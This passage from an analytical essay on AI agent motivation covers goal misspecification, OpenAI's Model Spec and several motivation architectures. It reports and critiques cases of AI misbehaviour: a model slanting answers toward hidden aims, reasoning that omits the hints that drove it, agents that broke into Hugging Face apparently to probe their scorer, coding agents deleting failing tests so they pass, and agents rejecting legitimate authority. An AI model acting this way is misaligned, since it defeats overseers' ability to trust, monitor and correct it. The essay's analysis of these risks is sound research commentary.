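| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
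| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The total falls by a factor of about 200 in one case and 5 in the other. This shows how much a reduction at each step would matter, but whether there should be a reduction depends only on the premises.

### Who interprets the sentence

The Lego example is convincing, and stating a goal in words is a big improvement on writing every reward by hand. But the agent's common sense comes from a network that developers trained with mathematical objectives, so some of the misspecification may have moved from the task to that network's training.

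Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves provide evidence of this. They report that language models trained on human feedback tend to change their answers to suit what they expect the user to think. They also describe how InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. They treat this behaviour as a case of goal misgeneralisation. If a language model can misgeneralise in this way, a clearly worded goal doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it as the user meant.

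Many goals aren't clearly worded. A user who asks an agent to clean up a repository relies on it to know that the tests should stay. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't learn such assumptions about people's wants from behaviour alone. A language model has probably picked up many of them, but it may know that people want to keep their tests and still not give that fact enough weight in a plan.

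### Whether the model could have aims of its own

Training might also leave a model with aims unrelated to the stated goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own goals. They think this is less worrying than it sounds, because the model doesn't know that its answers control an agent and so has no reason to slant them.

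This was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a coding model from November 2025 as built for long-running projects. A model trained to work as an agent and given a list of its tools has plenty of information about its role.

They add that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so to follow a secret long-term plan, the model would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. But a model with a stable aim might not need notes, because the same weights produce every answer and could bias each one toward that aim.

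Their best suggestion is to have an older, trusted model grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and to stop the agent whenever a plan fails the grading. This restores a separate evaluator, but it works only if the written plan accurately describes what the agent will do and the older model can understand it.

There is some evidence against relying on written reasoning. A 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave reasons for an answer without mentioning the hint in the prompt that had influenced them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, but this isn't reasonable, because an agent that reads emails and web pages will see other people's opinions all the time. They also reply that GPT-4 didn't make these mistakes when they tried similar prompts on it, which is a reasonable but limited point.

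A reader of the Alignment Forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay raised a related security concern. Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a similar design and had proposed demanding protections, but the reader saw no such discussion of language agents. Another critic, Yum, objects that agents that reliably follow instructions are also more useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini answers that the original claim concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI.

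The argument shows that people can now tell an agent what they want with far less effort, but not that the agent will act on the sentence alone.

### OpenAI's written specification

Developers try to shape the rest of the agent's motivation by writing down how the model should behave and training it to comply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) begins with the company's goals, which are to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm and protect its licence to operate. Because these goals can conflict, the specification gives the model a chain of command for deciding which instructions to follow.

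OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone.

In September 2025, OpenAI set the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and developers can't override rules at the root and system levels, such as those against helping to make a bomb. They can override defaults, which rank lower. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to insult them for fun. A hint is enough to override a default about tone, but only an explicit instruction can override one about truthfulness.

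This ranking removes the need to set some exchange rates. If the developer bans deleting tests, no number of user requests outweighs the ban, just as no learned value outweighs a rejection rule in Soar. But the ranking doesn't help when neither the developer nor the user has mentioned tests. For such cases, OpenAI added principles that agents should stay within an agreed scope and avoid or disclose irreversible actions. The model has to balance this caution against finishing the job quickly and well, which is the same trade-off as the one between minutes and vases, and no document specifies the exchange rate.

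OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values, though it can often replace detailed rules in mathematics. This fits the orthogonality thesis. Written rules also give people something more specific to debate than that instruction does.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards general principles. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes the company's announcement of a revision on 29 October 2026. Under the revised specification's five main values, the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, respect people's agency and show care. The revision drops most of the detailed guidance on style and explains how the model should use judgement in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human direction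 and oversight.

General values cover more cases than a list of rules, but it is harder to check whether an agent has followed them. If a user wants the tests deleted but colleagues depend on them, faithfulness to the user's intent conflicts with harm minimization, and two reasonable readers could disagree about whether the agent complied.

In either form, the specification is a written statement of the designer's objective, not a component of the agent. OpenAI calls it an interface rather than an implementation, and says its main readers are people. The specification usually describes behaviour the company expects within about three months, so training can lag behind it. OpenAI also admits that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations,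 which is called goal misgeneralisation.

To measure the gap, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the specification as possible. The company reports broad improvement in newer models, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by new rules.

### Do language models prefer some tasks to others?

If the assigned goal were an agent's only motivation, it should put the same effort into every task it can do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 1,305 tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral, all well behind the strongest models of 2026.

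Before each task, the researchers asked the model how motivated it was on a scale up to 100. The ratings varied widely but were consistent when the researchers asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the two sets. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings and repetitive ones low ratings, and task category explained 68% of the variation.

In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks to carry out. They were more likely to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

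Another language model graded the finished work. Higher motivation ratings correlated with better overall performance (0.33 to 0.41). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models also gave low ratings to tasks they couldn't or shouldn't do. A model that rates counting to a billion at 5 and then does it badly may only have predicted that it would fail.

Nahum and colleagues partly avoided this problem by adding different sentences before the same task. In one they promised a $1,000 reward, and in another they said the task was probably too hard and there was no point in trying. The discouraging sentences lowered reported motivation, effort and performance. The encouraging ones raised reported motivation but improved performance only for some models. The threat of losing money generally had more effect than the chance of gaining it.

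These results suggest that a goal sentence alone doesn't fix an agent's criteria, since other words in the prompt can change how hard it works. However, a model told "there is no point in trying hard" may be following an instruction not to try. A fairer test would discourage the model without mentioning effort, for instance by telling it that nobody had read the last ten reports.

The models' ratings also resembled human ones. Across 60 tasks, their ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with how motivated 162 survey participants thought a typical person would be, and 0.39 with how motivated the participants thought an AI would be. Participants expected an AI to have little interest in volunteering at an animal shelter, but the models reported high motivation. This could mean the models learned to describe motivation from human writing. Nahum and colleagues claim only that the models behave as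 if they had an internal state of motivation, not that they have one.

A much more serious case bears more directly on the worry about unassigned aims. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that their main aim seemed to be to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Training on scored tasks could plausibly give a model such an aim, though the finding doesn't establish where it came from.

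### A separate drive

Shkolnikov proposes giving language-model agents a motivation component, which he calls an artificial id. It would influence what the agent pursues, as the needs do in the 2026 conversational architecture, and the language model, which he calls the ego, would work out how to pursue it. The id would control whether the agent continues, stops or changes course, replacing some of the rules people now write into the harness. It would also keep adapting from one task to the next.

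His experiment tests whether a useful drive can develop without a reward or general reasoning. A simulated body moves around a dish that contains food. Its controller has only twenty adjustable numbers and a limited lifetime, but its clock runs twenty times more slowly near food. A controller that would last 100 steps elsewhere would last 2,000 beside food. When it expires, a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body. Controllers that stay near food last longer, so they have more chances to be copied.

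Shkolnikov ran this in three worlds, with 2,048 parallel lineages and three repetitions for each condition:

- In the first world, a built-in signal already guided the body roughly towards the food. The controllers learned to push backwards at a constant rate, which kept the body too slow to turn and left it just inside the feeding area. They used no sensors at all.
- In the second world, the built-in guidance was out of date. The controllers learned to use a local food sensor and spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time near food in the three runs. The best constant push managed 40.5%, and a controller that Shkolnikov built by hand managed 67.4%.
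- In the third world, he swapped left and right in the food sensor halfway through. Controllers that could no longer change fell below 1%, while populations that kept evolving recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs.

This shows that a simple controller can acquire useful behaviour and replace it when conditions change, but the designer still has to specify a criterion. Shkolnikov acknowledges that survival acts as a fitness criterion for the population, even though no controller receives a reward. He chose to make food slow the clock, and in the first world the controllers met the survival criterion in a way he hadn't expected.

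The designer of a coding agent would face the same choice. If the agent's id sustained whatever behaviour left all the tests passing, it would sustain deleting the failing tests. That might be easier to discover than repairing the code, just as pushing backwards was easier to discover than steering. If the id carried its habits between tasks, the agent could delete tests in the next repository too.

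Shkolnikov didn't test an id together with a language model. In a combined system, the language model would still turn the id's priorities into plans, and it would keep any dispositions it got from training. The id would therefore add a source of motivation without removing the one in the model's weights. The id could change what the agent attempts, but as a safeguard, Shkolnikov has a system outside both the id and the language model decide which actions the agent may carry out.

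### A layer that questions objectives

Chang proposes adding a component that evaluates whether an agent should pursue an objective at all. He calls this wisdom, and distinguishes it from intelligence, which pursues an objective once somebody has set it. Before the agent acts, the component must specify how far ahead it considers consequences, whose interests it counts and which losses are irreversible.

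The layer has four parts. The first rewrites the objective:

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

where U is the original objective, H is the time horizon, R covers the people affected and I covers irreversible loss. Another part checks whether an action is admissible under legitimate human authority. Chang counts Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using written rules to critique a model's outputs, as one possible version of this check. A controller then settles conflicts by revising the objective, choosing a reversible action, asking people or refusing. The last part lets people revise the layer's own rules while protecting some of them from change.

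For the coding agent, U might be a tidy repository. With a longer horizon, the agent would also consider bugs that appear next year, and with a wider circle of people, it would consider the other developers. Deleting the only copy of a test would count as an irreversible loss. The agent might then move old files to an archive and ask about the tests.

Chang keeps these considerations separate and applies vetoes before ranking plans. This would avoid the flaw in the conversational architecture's scoring, where a benefit under one goal can outweigh a strong objection under another.

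Chang gives no formula for T and no experimental results, leaving both to later work. A language-model agent also has no explicit U to put into the formula, since its objective is partly in a sentence and partly in its weights. The layer could rewrite the sentence but not the dispositions in the weights. If another language model decides who is affected and what counts as irreparable, that model's training has to be right too.

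Chang argues that more intelligence won't supply good objectives by itself, which seems correct. But the same reasoning applies to the layer, because somebody has to supply its standards.

In one of Chang's cases, an employee discovers that their institution is defrauding the public and has forbidden anyone to disclose it. Chang concludes that a wise system must check that the authority over it is legitimate, not just formally authorized. OpenAI's chain of command requires much less of this judgement. The risk in Chang's approach is that an agent able to reject a corrupt authority might also mistakenly reject a legitimate one, including the people trying to correct that mistake.

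Of all these parts, a separate permission check is the easiest to build now, because it works without any information about the agent's goals. A program can block the agent from deleting test files, whatever reason the agent gives. But the agent could still empty each file unless the program's rules also forbid that.
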